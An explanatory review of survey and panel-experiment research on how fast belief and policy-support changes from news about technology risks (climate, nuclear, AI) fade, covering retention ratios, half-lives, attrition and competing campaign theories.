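# How quickly changed beliefs about technology risk fade after people read news coverage

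## How the fading of a belief is measured

News coverage of the dangers of a technology, such as a vaccine, a nuclear reactor or an artificial intelligence (AI) system, often changes what readers believe and which policies they favour. Much of the change is usually temporary. Political scientists, psychologists and economists measure how fast it fades by questioning people straight after they read something and again days, weeks or months later. The speed matters to anyone who hopes that a warning will lead to action, because a parliament can take a year to pass a law and the change may have faded by then.

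Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, measured how beliefs fade by asking people the same questions several times after an online survey experiment. Five groups each read a newspaper op-ed on a different subject (climate policy, veterans, Wall Street, a flat tax or the railway company Amtrak), and a sixth group read none. Everyone answered questions on all five subjects straight away, then again after 10 and 30 days without seeing the op-eds again. Right after reading, each group's answers on the subject of its own op-ed differed clearly from the other groups' answers. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, put the shift at about half a point on a seven-point scale. 52% of the difference remained on day 10 and 50% on day 30.

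Researchers measure fading in groups, because nobody knows what a particular reader would have said without the article. The initial effect is the difference between people who read an article and a comparison group, measured straight after reading. Persistence is the percentage of that difference that remains when the same people answer again later.

### What can fade

"Opinion" covers at least five things, which may fade at different speeds. For example, a reader could remember an accident's death toll for years but stop worrying within days. A factual belief is about something that someone could check, such as how many people an accident killed. Worry is a feeling about the danger. Salience is how highly a person ranks the issue among current concerns, and pollsters often measure it by asking for the country's most important problem. Policy support is agreement with a particular measure,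 such as a ban or a licensing rule. Behaviour is what people do, such as signing a petition, giving money or refusing an injection.

Economists have good evidence that information can change people's beliefs without changing their policy preferences, even at the start. Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2023), in *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, reviewed studies that give randomly chosen people a piece of information and measure what changes. In one, Americans who saw accurate figures on incomes became 12 percentage points more likely to believe that inequality had grown, but their policy preferences hardly changed. Another experiment made people much more pessimistic about poor children's chances of rising, with essentially no average effect on the policies they wanted. There are exceptions, such as a study in which research evidence that low-skilled immigration does not harm the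 labour market moved beliefs by 17% of a standard deviation (a common measure of how widely answers vary) and support for such immigration by 14%.

A claim that "the effect lasted" means little unless readers know which outcome the researchers asked about. If the news coverage never changed people's support for a policy, there is no effect on that support to track over time.

### Experiments, before-and-after surveys and polls

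The strongest design for this question is the panel experiment. Researchers recruit volunteers and use a computer to assign them at random either to read the article or to join a control group. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and prior worry, and also in traits that nobody thought to ask about. The control group reads nothing, or reads something on another subject. Haaland and colleagues see an advantage in giving it different information on the same subject, because this draws both groups' attention to the subject equally. Everyone then answers questions about their beliefs, and the researchers subtract the control group's average from the readers' average. Weeks later they ask the same people the same questions, without showing the article again, and repeat the subtraction. An election or a heatwave between the two dates affects both groups, so subtracting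 removes its average effect unless the article has changed how people react to it.

In a before-and-after survey without a control group, the same people answer questions, read something, and answer again. This design is cheaper, and some studies of warnings about AI use it. It can show that answers changed, but it gives weak evidence of why. As Haaland and colleagues point out, even people who receive no information may answer more accurately the second time, because they think harder or because they mistyped the first time. The problem grows over several weeks, as other events also affect answers. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) questioned the same US adults about the economy in September, October and November 2026. Between the October and November surveys, the country held its midterm elections and share prices fell.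 Without a control group, a researcher who had given these people an article in October could not have separated its later effect from the effects of those events.

Repeated public polls ask the same question of a new sample each time. The samples are drawn from the whole public, including people who never saw the coverage, and the answers reflect the effects of repetition, conversation and opposing replies, which an experiment leaves out. But a poll cannot link a change in answers to a particular article, and the overall result may stay the same while people change their minds in opposite directions.

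Experiments and polls can give very different estimates of how news changes beliefs, as a study that used both shows. Each spring the trustees of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, forecast when its fund will run out. Barabas and Jerit (2008), in *Survey Experiments and the External Validity of Treatments*, surveyed Americans shortly before and shortly after the 2007 forecast, which 42 news outlets covered in 48 stories. They asked whether Medicare or Social Security, the state pension, would run short first. Among people who got no information in the survey, 32% correctly chose Medicare before the news and 36% after it, a difference well within sampling error. Among people surveyed before the forecast who were given both programmes' dates to read, 58% were right. The experiment estimates the effect on people who read the information, while the poll measures the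 effect of coverage across the whole population, including many people who weren't following it.

### The retention ratio and the half-life

Write E(0) for the initial effect and E(t) for the difference between the same groups t days later. The retention ratio is the later effect divided by the initial one:

R(t) = E(t) / E(0)

For the op-eds, R(30) is 0.50. A ratio of 1 means that nothing has faded, and 0 means that the groups have become indistinguishable.

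Studies follow up after different intervals, which makes their ratios hard to compare. Half a shift surviving for a day is a different result from half surviving for a year. The half-life puts them on one scale, at the price of an assumption, namely that the effect shrinks by the same proportion every day. Then E(t) = E(0)e^(−kt), where k is the daily rate of decay. Dividing by E(0) and taking logarithms gives k = ln(1/R)/t. The effect halves when e^(−kh) = 1/2, so the half-life h is ln 2 / k, or

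h = t × ln 2 / ln(1/R)

If half the effect remains at 30 days, then ln(1/R) = ln 2 and the half-life is 30 days. If a quarter remains at 14 days, the effect has halved twice, so ln(1/R) = ln 4 = 2 ln 2 and the half-life is 14/2 = 7 days.

Haaland and colleagues collected figures of this kind for economic expectations. The experiments report a learning rate, which is how far a person's belief moves toward new information as a share of the initial gap between them. For recession expectations, the learning rate was 0.32 right after people received a professional forecast and 0.13 two weeks later. For information on past house prices, it was 0.18 at first and 0.13 after two months. If the effects fade at a constant rate, their half-lives are about 11 days and about four months. Persistence in the full table ranges from 0% for company managers' economic expectations after six months to 126% for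 managers' inflation expectations after three months. A ratio above 100% has no half-life and may mean that the effect grew or that one of the two measurements was inaccurate.

When the initial effect is close to zero, a small error in it can give the ratio an absurd positive or negative value, as Coppock found in some of his comparisons. The ratio also describes groups rather than individuals. In Coppock's example, half the sample shifts by one point at first and later shifts back, while the other half does not react at first but later shifts by one point. The ratio is exactly 1, even though everyone's opinion changed between the two surveys.

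### Why one follow-up is not enough

The op-ed experiment is a good test of the constant-rate assumption because it has two follow-ups. The effect was 52% of its initial size on day 10 and 50% on day 30. The half-life calculated from day 10 alone is just under 11 days, which predicts that only 14% of the effect would remain on day 30. The half-life calculated from day 30 alone is 30 days, which predicts that 79% would remain on day 10. Neither half-life fits both measurements, because the effect dropped quickly at first and then barely changed.

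A curve with a lasting remainder fits better:

E(t) = L + (E0 − L)e^(−kt)

E0 is the initial effect, also written E(0), and L is the part of it that does not fade within the period studied. The rest, E0 − L, decays at rate k. When L = 0, the formula reduces to steady decay.

A single follow-up measurement can't determine both of the curve's unknowns, L and k. Any remainder L from zero up to the measured value fits with the right k. The table shows three curves that all pass through 50% on day 30.

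| Lasting remainder (share of initial effect) | Day 10 | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 50% | 13% | 2% |
| 25% | 77% | 50% | 28% | 25% |
| 40% | 73% | 50% | 40% | 40% |

The two cases are identical on day 30, but after six months almost none of the article's effect remains in one, while two fifths remains in the other. An extra survey on day 10 would do little to distinguish them, because sampling error can easily hide a gap of six points. A late survey would distinguish them, but late surveys are expensive. A few researchers do pay for several waves of surveys, and one experiment on climate news had four.

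For the op-eds, the two follow-ups give a remainder of about 50% and a half-life of roughly two days for the part that fades. The estimate of the remainder is more reliable than that of the half-life, because the drop from 52% to 50% is smaller than the margin of error. Thirty days of data are also too few to distinguish a permanent change from a very slow decline.

Psychologists who study memory have had the same difficulty for much longer. Rubin and Wenzel (1996), in *One Hundred Years of Forgetting*, fitted 105 mathematical functions to 210 published sets of forgetting data, each with at least five points in time, and found the best four hard to tell apart. Averell and Heathcote, in *The form of the forgetting curve and the fate of memories*, tested volunteers at intervals from one minute to 28 days. They could not settle the curve's shape either, because one criterion favoured an exponential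 and another a power function. But in all their analyses, memory levelled off above chance. This makes it plausible that part of a change in belief lasts too, although recalling studied material is very different from holding a view on nuclear power.

*Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, a five-wave experiment on climate messages, shows how a single follow-up could mislead a campaigner into thinking that repetition produces lasting support. One week after treatment, people who had received one message kept 32% of the effect, and people who had received three kept 83%. These figures imply half-lives of about four days and 26 days. By eight weeks, however, the advantage of repetition had disappeared, with 6 to 8% of individuals still persuaded.

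### What distorts the numbers

Attrition, the loss of participants between one survey and the next, affects every panel. The consumer-confidence panel of autumn 2026 began with 1,999 people; 70% came back after four weeks and 52% after eight. Losing people at random only makes the estimates less precise, but they become biased if the article itself influences who returns. If sceptics who read an alarming piece are annoyed and ignore the second invitation, the remaining readers look more convinced than the original group was, and the effect seems to last. Coppock calculates the initial effect only among people who later return, so that both halves of the ratio describe the same people, but he still has to assume that the treatment did not change who came back. Researchers can partly check this by comparing drop-out across groups. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*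 (2026), 82% of participants returned after at least four weeks, with no evidence that the rate differed between conditions. Haaland and colleagues describe the usual follow-up time of one to eight weeks after the information as a compromise, because a longer wait tests persistence better but brings fewer people back.

A demand effect is a change in answers that comes from guessing what the researcher wants. It tends to be strongest right after the article, so it inflates the initial effect and makes the effect seem to fade more than it does. Suppose an article permanently shifts support for a law by 6 points, and politeness adds another 4 only on the day. The measured effect falls from 10 to 6, giving a retention ratio of 0.6, even though nobody has changed back. To address this, Haaland and colleagues describe disguising the follow-up as a separate study, with a generic invitation, a new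 consent form and some unrelated questions at the start. The polarization experiment also presented its second survey as unrelated to the first.

Politeness is unlikely to explain most of the fading in anonymous online surveys. Mummolo and Peterson (2019) told randomly chosen participants what the researchers expected to find, in five experimental designs with more than 12,000 respondents, and the effects did not change. A review from June 2026, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. Haaland and colleagues would still worry about sensitive subjects.

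Survey questions can affect later answers. People drift towards a number they have just seen, a habit known as anchoring. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) still detected the influence of numerical anchors up to nine days later, though much weakened, so a one-week follow-up may be too early to avoid it. The Haaland review recommends following up after a few weeks, partly because anchoring is short-lived. Repeating a question can also make an effect seem to last when it hasn't. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) retested people in three countries a week after they had received help with fact-checking. The apparent lasting benefit in the US sample came entirely from items that participants had already seen.

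Most studies are also far too small to detect an effect that has faded by half. Haaland and colleagues recommend at least 700 people per group, which gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 15% of a standard deviation. If 30% will drop out before the follow-up, the study has to start with 1,000 per group. This calculation assumes that the effect is as large at the follow-up as it was at the start, which is what the study is meant to test. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people, or 2,800 per group at the follow-up and 4,000 at the start.

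A small study will often find a statistically significant effect at first and a non-significant one later. The later result means only that the data cannot rule out zero, not that the effect vanished. Coppock cites an experiment by Druckman and Nelson in which a news frame raised support for a bill by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. Ten days later, when only about half the sample returned, the difference was 0.41, which was not statistically distinguishable from either zero or 0.71. The result is best reported as a retention ratio of 0.58 with a wide margin of error.

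When analysts pool many trials, chance can instead make persistence look too high. They commonly plot each trial's later effect against its initial effect and take the slope as the average persistence. Gilbert and Himmelsbach (2026), in *Why Fadeout is (Probably) Worse Than We Think*, show why this slope tends to be too high. If unusually receptive people happen to be placed in the treated group, both effects come out too large, because the same people are measured each time. The bias is worst in small trials. In data from 60 studies of programmes to build social and cognitive skills, the usual method gave a persistence of 43%, which fell to 33% after allowing for a moderate correlation of 0.5 between a person's scores at the two dates.

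The control group's answers can also change. The gap between the groups shrinks if readers forget what they read, but it also shrinks if the control group learns the same thing from the news. In a second part of their Medicare study, Barabas and Jerit followed 1,050 people over several weeks. At first, 64% of those who had read the two programmes' dates gave the correct answer, against 47% of the control group. By the second survey, the readers had fallen to 49% and the control group had barely changed, so the gap shrank because readers forgot. If the readers had stayed at 64% and the control group had risen to the same level, the retention ratio would also have been close to zero, even though more people knew the answer than before. That is a real possibility for a subject that stays in the headlines, and only the two groups' separate answers at each date can distinguish it from forgetting.

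## Three views of what a warning leaves behind

People who agree on how fast an effect fades can still disagree about whether a warning was worth publishing. If half the effect remains after a month, that may satisfy a campaigner who can place an article every month, but it is a problem for one who needs a year of public pressure. Researchers and campaigners tend to hold one of three views. The fading view is that a warning produces a few weeks of concern and must then be repeated. The accumulation view is that each warning has some lasting effect, so many warnings add up. The timing view is that the rate of fading matters little, because governments make laws during short bursts of attention and the laws stay in force afterwards.

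### The fading view

In *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (2022), the US researchers Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood try to explain why the public remains wrong about many issues when experiments show that factual information can make people's beliefs more accurate. Their experiment, on news about climate change, led them to conclude that the effects of science coverage fade with time and exposure to skeptical opinion content. A common alternative explanation is that people reject facts that clash with their politics.

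They argue that readers accept accurate reporting. Republicans and people who had rejected human-caused climate change also moved towards the scientific consensus, and readers became more supportive of government action. But the change fades within weeks, and an opinion piece that casts doubt on the science can reverse it. News organisations rarely repeat facts that are no longer new. If this is right, people stay misinformed because they see accurate reports too rarely, even though each report convinces them at the time. In the Global Plant Council's *Science coverage of climate change can change minds briefly*, a repost of a university press release, Wood said that people need to hear the same accurate messages "again and again", and that "the news media isn't designed to act that way".

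The fading view explains how experiments can succeed while public knowledge stays poor. A simpler explanation is that most people never read the articles, as seems to have happened with the Medicare forecast of 2007. Both explanations imply a need for more coverage, but only the fading view implies that the coverage must continue indefinitely.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, reach an equally gloomy conclusion about AI for different reasons. They want a public movement for AI regulation, and they argue that warnings of human extinction have failed to create one. Their first premise is that governments respond to voters on the issues voters rank highly, while officials and lobbyists largely settle the rest. Most people approve of strong rules for AI, but they rank it below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment, so their approval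 creates little political pressure.

The second premise is that extinction warnings don't raise that ranking. In 2023 the US non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, called for a pause in AI development. Both made headlines, but online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to AI chatbots.

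Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death, and cling harder to their existing worldview when they get one. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapidly self-improving AI seem unrealistic to them. And they engage more easily with dangers they can relate to their own lives, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, seems to contradict this because it did affect public opinion, but the researchers reply that nuclear war was not remote from its audience's experience, since everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. The researchers recommend warnings about jobs and children, which did best when they tested messages on the public, while warnings about extinction did worst.

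This argument is about a warning's theme and doesn't address how quickly the warning's effect fades. If a message never engages its readers, it has no effect that could fade. The argument therefore gives a reason to be pessimistic about famous warnings, as the fading view does, but it doesn't support the explanation that Nyhan, Porter and Wood give. Search counts are also a weak measure of mobilisation, because people can support a law without looking it up.

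### The accumulation view

Coppock gives a reason to expect part of a change to stay. He treats a survey answer as a weighted sum of considerations, meaning the things that a person thinks bear on the question:

Y = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

Each c is a consideration, and each w is the weight it gets when someone answers. An article can remind readers of a consideration they already had, which increases its weight, or it can give them new information, which adds a consideration. Coppock hypothesizes that the effects of reminders are fleeting and those of new information last longer.

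Suppose someone supports stricter nuclear safety rules because they fear accidents (weight 0.5) and distrust power companies (weight 0.2). An article recalling Chernobyl raises the weight on accidents to 0.8. Another article, reporting cracks in a local reactor, leaves both weights unchanged but adds a new consideration with a weight of 0.3. If each unit of weight counts equally, both articles raise support by the same amount. Some weeks later, the weight on accidents has fallen to 0.6 and the weight on the cracks to 0.2. A third of the effect of the Chernobyl reminder remains (0.1 out of 0.3), compared with two thirds of the effect of the new information about the cracks (0.2 out of 0.3).

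Coppock chose the weights in this example to illustrate the hypothesis, so the arithmetic is not evidence for it. He does have some evidence from 18 panel experiments, in which the effects he classed as information lasted longer on average. But he made the classification himself, and the experiments also differed in subject and format, so something else may account for the result. He suggests that people give a new consideration too much weight at first and less later, but still keep it in mind. That would explain why the effect in the op-ed experiment dropped quickly and then levelled off.

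Coppock also describes an intermediate kind of message, which links something people already care about to a new subject. An article connecting AI to children's safety would be an example. He expects such links to last longer than plain reminders, which gives campaigners a second reason to try the themes that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend.

The part of an effect that lasts matters most when people read many articles. Suppose that an article each month raises support for a law by 4 points. If the whole effect halves every month, the total climbs towards 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8 points but never passes it, and it falls to 1 point within three months of the last article. If instead half of each effect is permanent and the other half soon fades, twelve articles raise support by a lasting 24 points. This assumes that the twelfth article works as well as the first on the same readers, and that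 nobody argues back. Coppock suggests that the effects of a two-year election campaign might build up in this way, but his experiments did not test it.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles about threats to human survival in Dutch and international media, bases its work on the idea that awareness accumulates. Its director, Otto Barten, argues that people won't demand a solution to a problem they haven't noticed. He calls low awareness a major reason for the failure of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Articles can also have indirect effects, because some readers write or speak to large audiences. The Observatory reported that a leading Dutch columnist had taken up the subject and that another journalist was planning a long article.

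For the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, researchers asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The share who named AI grew from 7% in December 2022 to 34% in 2026. Awareness would rise like this if the effects of warnings accumulated, but also if there were a series of temporary increases, each reaching a higher level because the news about AI was more alarming. The Observatory suggests that faster progress in AI and a summer of incidents involving rogue AI may have caused the latest increase.

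### Where "about half persists" comes from

The Existential Risk Observatory also justifies its media work with an estimate of how many changed opinions last. In January 2022 it wrote that, according to research, 15 to 20% of readers change their opinion after reading an op-ed, and about half of these changes last. In March 2023 it published a study of warnings about AI that had not measured how long the effects lasted. On that point, the Observatory's *Paper Summary* cited "previous research" that about half of such effects persist. Barten later told potential donors that 34 to 50% of readers newly connect AI with human extinction after reading the organisation's articles, and that about half of this effect lasts.

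The source is almost certainly the op-ed experiment by Coppock, Ekins and Kirby. In Yale News' *Study shows newspaper op-eds change minds* (2018), Coppock said that 50% of the control group agreed with the op-ed writers, compared with 65 to 70% of the readers. This gap of 15 to 20 points shrank by about half in 10 days. *This column will probably change your mind* (Ekins, Coppock and Kirby, 2018) gives the example of an op-ed on veterans' health care whose effect fell from 28 points to 14 after a month.

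Half is a fair summary of that experiment, but none of its five op-eds warned about a technology. All of them argued for libertarian positions. The one on climate change was reassuring. In it, the physicist Richard Lindzen defended scientists who question "alarmist" claims, and it made readers less likely to call climate change a crisis. Coppock and colleagues measured attitudes to policies and institutions, whereas the Observatory counts people who name AI as a possible cause of extinction. The phrase "over time" also omits that the last survey was after 30 days.

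The 15 to 20% figure also depends on where the researchers set the cutoff for agreement. They combined several answers into a scale and put the cutoff at the control group's midpoint, so half of that group "agreed" by definition. The op-eds then raised agreement among the general public by an average of 20 points, but by only 13 when the cutoff was a quarter of the way up the control group. The study also measured groups rather than individuals, so it doesn't show that half of the people who changed their minds kept their new views.

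Coppock and colleagues warn that their estimates may be an upper bound, since newspaper readers can skip an article that the paid volunteers were shown. They assume that at most a quarter of the people who read an opinion section read any particular op-ed, and calculate that even a successful one shifts national opinion by about 0.02 percentage points. The Observatory's 2022 post instead cites the two newspapers' whole claimed readership, about 1.2 million people. The Observatory borrowed "half" from other subjects, and it is a reasonable first guess for warnings about AI.

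### The timing view

Other scholars assume that public concern will fade, and ask what governments do before it does. In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in an essay on environmental politics, *Up and Down with Ecology*. At first, experts know about a problem but the public pays it little attention. Then a dramatic event makes people alarmed and enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. They gradually learn how much money and sacrifice a solution would take. Interest declines as some people become discouraged, others get bored and news coverage shifts to a newer problem. In the final stage the problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes that governments set up during the period of enthusiasm continue to operate.

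In this cycle, people can remember the facts and go on believing that pollution is dangerous while they think about it less. A panel experiment that found perfectly stable beliefs would therefore be compatible with Downs's account.

The political scientist John Kingdon explained why public attention to a problem sometimes leads to a law and sometimes doesn't. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Officials notice a problem through a crisis or a worrying statistic. Specialists spend years refining proposals, often before anyone in power wants them. Elections and shifts in the national mood change what politicians will support. A policy window opens when advocates can bring all three together. It may close within weeks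 or months because people turn to other issues, officials believe they have dealt with the problem, or nobody has a workable proposal ready.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, called the events that open such windows "focusing events". These are sudden, rare and harmful events, such as oil spills and nuclear accidents, that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. In his account, a disaster gives groups that already wanted change new evidence and a larger audience, so its effect on policy depends partly on whether an organised group exists to use it.

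Together these ideas support planning around short peaks in concern. Concern will fall whatever campaigners do, but a bill needs public pressure only until the vote. Once it is law, opponents need a majority to repeal it. Having a bill ready therefore matters more than trying to sustain concern. If the effect of a warning halves every 30 days, half of it remains when a finished bill comes to a vote a month later, but less than a thousandth remains if drafting the bill takes a year.

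Campaigners disagree about whether AI policy is ready for a burst of concern. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that good practices already exist and that governments don't enforce them because too few influential policymakers believe in the problem. Barten, posting as Otto, wrote that a window of opportunity was opening but robust proposals for regulation were lacking. If he was right, a burst of concern would have come too early to be much use.

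The timing view has two weak points. A law still needs money, enforcement and updating after the vote, and by then the public may have stopped watching. If lobbyists and officials settle the issues that voters ignore, as Trippenbach and colleagues believe, they can weaken a law in the years after it passes. The view also fits accidents better than news articles, because Birkland's focusing events do harm or reveal it, while a newspaper warning describes harm that has yet to happen.

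### Where the views part

The three views disagree on six questions that evidence could help settle. For each question, the table gives a finding that would count against each view.

| Question | Against the fading view | Against the accumulation view | Against the timing view |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much survives? | A large share of the effect remains after months without further coverage | Almost nothing remains after a few months | Governments pass more laws where more concern survives, however high the peak was |
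| What makes it survive? | New facts last without repetition | New facts fade as fast as reminders | Laws depend on what the public has learned, whether or not advocates had a proposal ready |
| Does repetition add up? | Repeated warnings build support that stays when they stop | Later warnings add nothing, or the gain disappears when they stop | Slowly growing support leads to laws without a crisis |
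| Do real events act like articles? | A single accident changes opinion for decades, without constant reminders | Opinion returns to its old level even after repeated accidents | Laws are no more common after accidents than in quiet years |
| Is AI a special case? | Warnings about AI last far longer than articles about climate change | Warnings about AI leave nothing, even among people who had never heard of the danger | AI changes so fast that a law from one window is useless before the next |
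| Does law need lasting concern? | Brief peaks produce strong laws that survive | Awareness stays high for years and no law follows | Governments repeal laws, or stop enforcing them, when concern falls |

When only 7% of Americans named AI as a possible cause of extinction, an article on the subject gave most readers something new to consider. Coppock's hypothesis implies that as the argument becomes familiar, the same article becomes a reminder, and its effect should fade faster. Campaigners would then need new facts, such as the details of an actual incident, to have a lasting effect. But AI may be a special case, because people who use it every day are reminded of it without reading the news, which might keep an earlier warning in mind for longer.

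## What is left of one article about climate change

*Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* describes an experiment that Nyhan, Porter and Wood designed to separate two reasons an article's effect might disappear. They surveyed the same Americans in four waves and randomly assigned the articles each person read. Some articles reported the science of climate change. Others were opinion pieces that doubted it, news stories about the fight between Democrats and Republicans over the issue, or articles on unrelated subjects. By the fourth wave, 2,898 people were still taking part.

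If people read a science article and then only unrelated ones, the effect can shrink because time passes or because of what they read outside the study. If they read a sceptical column instead of the unrelated articles, any extra decline comes from the column. The effect shrank in the first case and shrank further in the second, which is the basis for the view that changed beliefs fade. In *New Study Finds Belief in Climate Change Drops Amid Skeptical Content*, a press release from George Washington University's Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics, Porter's team described the benefits of science coverage as "all but eliminated" once people read sceptical articles. The columns moved Republicans more than Democrats. Stories about the partisan conflict over climate change did not have this effect, so people can apparently read that a subject is controversial and still keep what they have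 learned about it.

An earlier experiment with 2,167 people, *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017), measured how much a single opposing message can undo a change in belief. Reading about the scientific consensus on human-caused climate change raised people's estimates of how many scientists agree by about 20 percentage points. If they then read misinformation disputing the consensus, their estimates ended up no higher than those of people who had read neither message. The same misinformation lowered estimates by only 9 points among people who had read nothing about the consensus. Its effect was therefore about twice as large on a belief formed a few minutes earlier, perhaps because people hold new beliefs less firmly than ones they have had for years. Newspaper readers also come across sceptical columns, so an experiment that shows people only the accurate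 article may overstate how long its effect would last in ordinary life.

### What there is to fade

In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025) measured how much a single news article initially changes readers' views on climate change. They recruited 1,000 American climate sceptics and analysed the answers of 935. Two thirds of them read one of 60 real news articles about climate change, none longer than 500 words. The rest read about space exploration or the value of education. Afterwards everyone answered 12 questions about climate change and decided how much of a bonus payment to give to a campaign group that supported or opposed climate policy.

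The articles raised belief in the urgency of climate change by 0.23 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, that moves the average sceptic above 59% of the control group. Support for climate policies, plans to change personal behaviour and donations did not change overall. An index weighting all four outcomes equally rose by only 0.07 standard deviations, which moves the average sceptic above 53% of the control group. Milder sceptics became more supportive of climate policies, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence.

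The 60 articles are probably not much more persuasive than other short climate stories, even though the researchers picked ones that people in earlier surveys expected to be persuasive. Sceptics predicted that the articles would backfire on other sceptics by half a standard deviation, climate advocates predicted almost no change, and neither group could tell which articles would work better than others. A more serious reason these figures could be too high is that the articles appeared without the name of the newspaper. A sceptic who saw that a story came from a distrusted paper might have dismissed it.

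Tohidi and colleagues did not question their participants again, and it would have been hard to learn much from a follow-up because the effects were small. By the rule of thumb from Haaland and colleagues (700 people per group to detect 0.15 standard deviations), a follow-up would need about 1,200 people per group to detect half of the effect on beliefs, and about 12,000 per group to detect half of the effect on the index. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would lower both numbers, but no ordinary panel experiment could measure how quickly such a small change in overall attitudes fades.

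Other experiments also find that climate information changes factual beliefs more easily than other attitudes. Rode and colleagues (2021) put a statement about the scientific consensus inside a news article and tested it on 1,048 people. It raised their estimate of how many scientists agree but changed no other climate attitude. The 20-point gain in the misinformation experiment was also in what people think scientists believe, so it is weak evidence of a change in their own beliefs. Nyhan, Porter and Wood, by contrast, found more support for government action immediately after people read science coverage. Their sample was larger and included people who already accepted the science, so they had a better chance of detecting a small shift.

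### Six months after one paragraph

Deryugina and Shurchkov (2016), in *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change*, waited six months before surveying people again, while most researchers wait a few weeks. In April 2013, 1,300 Americans completed their online survey. A third of them read a paragraph reporting a poll of US climate scientists. In the poll, 94% agreed that global warming was certainly under way and 88% that human activities were certainly accelerating it, while 9% thought the science too uncertain to require immediate policy decisions. Another third read a similar paragraph without the numbers, and the rest read nothing. That autumn, 747 of the 1,300 answered the same questions again.

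The figures were news to most people, since the control group guessed that only 72% of scientists believed warming was under way. Almost two thirds of readers doubted that the poll represented all scientists who knew about the subject. Even so, the paragraph with numbers changed readers' beliefs, while the one without numbers had no detectable effect on them. This fits Coppock's distinction between reminders and new information, because most Americans had already heard that scientists agree but did not know how many.

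The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between people who read the numbers and the control group. Each answer is the probability that a person assigned to the statement.

| Statement | Straight after reading | Six months later | 95% range for the later effect | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is under way | 5.9 | 3.3 | −1.8 to 8.3 | 0.55 |
| Human activities are accelerating it | 5.1 | 2.5 | −2.4 to 7.4 | 0.49 |
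| The Earth will warm by at least 2.5°F by 2050 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 1.3 to 11.1 | 1.07 |
| The Earth will warm by at least 5°F by 2050 | 5.9 | 4.3 | −1.0 to 9.5 | 0.72 |

If the first two ratios are right, the effect has a half-life of roughly six or seven months. That is far longer than the half-life of about four days for a single climate message in *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, and it would count against the view that such effects fade quickly.

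But the ranges for three of the four beliefs include both zero and the full original effect. Deryugina and Shurchkov call their long-run results inconclusive. They calculated that they would have needed about 2,600 people across the two groups to detect an effect of 3.3 points, and 5,200 to detect one of 2.5. At the follow-up they had about 250 people in each of their three groups.

The result for 2.5°F of warming is weaker than it looks. At the follow-up, the same readers were also 4.9 points more likely than the control group to expect the Earth to *cool* by at least 2.5°F, though nothing in the paragraph they read supported that. Chance could plausibly explain both results. Alternatively, the readers may have come to expect large changes in either direction, which is not what the paragraph said.

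Selective attrition probably does not explain the result, because people dropped out at similar rates in all three groups. The control group also does not seem to have caught up much by learning the same thing elsewhere, even though the United Nations' climate panel published a major report on the science three days before the follow-up began. Across the whole sample, the average probability people gave that warming was under way went from 74% to 73%, and the average probability that humans were accelerating it stayed at 68%.

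The paragraph did not detectably change people's views on policy, even though one of its three figures was about policy. Participants rated how likely it was that the science was too uncertain to require immediate decisions. The readers' average was 0.8 points below the control group's at first and 1.1 points below after six months, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Participants could also give part of a possible $50 prize to a charity that promotes energy efficiency. On average they offered $8.72, and the readers offered 78 cents more than the control group, a difference well within sampling error. Deryugina and Shurchkov suggest that people look to climate scientists for facts but not for policy advice, which also depends on costs and ethics.

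Still, the finding of no effect on policy views is uncertain. The initial estimate has a margin of error of about four points, so the true change could have been a fall of nearly five points, almost as large as the effects on belief.

### Two months after a warning about floods and earthquakes

A smaller and more recent experiment seems to show a complete return to old beliefs. In late 2024, Burro, Castagnetti and colleagues (2026, *The impact of environmental risk information on beliefs and home insurance decisions*) asked 300 Italians with financial wealth of €50,000 to €500,000 how many of 1,000 randomly chosen Italian homes faced a medium or high risk from earthquakes, landslides, floods or coastal erosion. The average guess was 334. Half of the participants then read in a short text that the true share was over 80%, and guessed again. Their average rose from 319 to 475. When asked how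 many of 1,000 homes like their own a natural disaster would hit within five years, they also raised their estimate, by 151.

In February 2025, a survey company questioned 150 of the 300 people again. After allowing for each person's original guess, the readers' estimate of the national risk was only 11 homes higher than the control group's, or 7% of the initial rise. The original guesses still predicted people's answers in February, while the revised guesses, made just after reading, added almost nothing to the prediction. People seem to have gone back to what they believed before reading.

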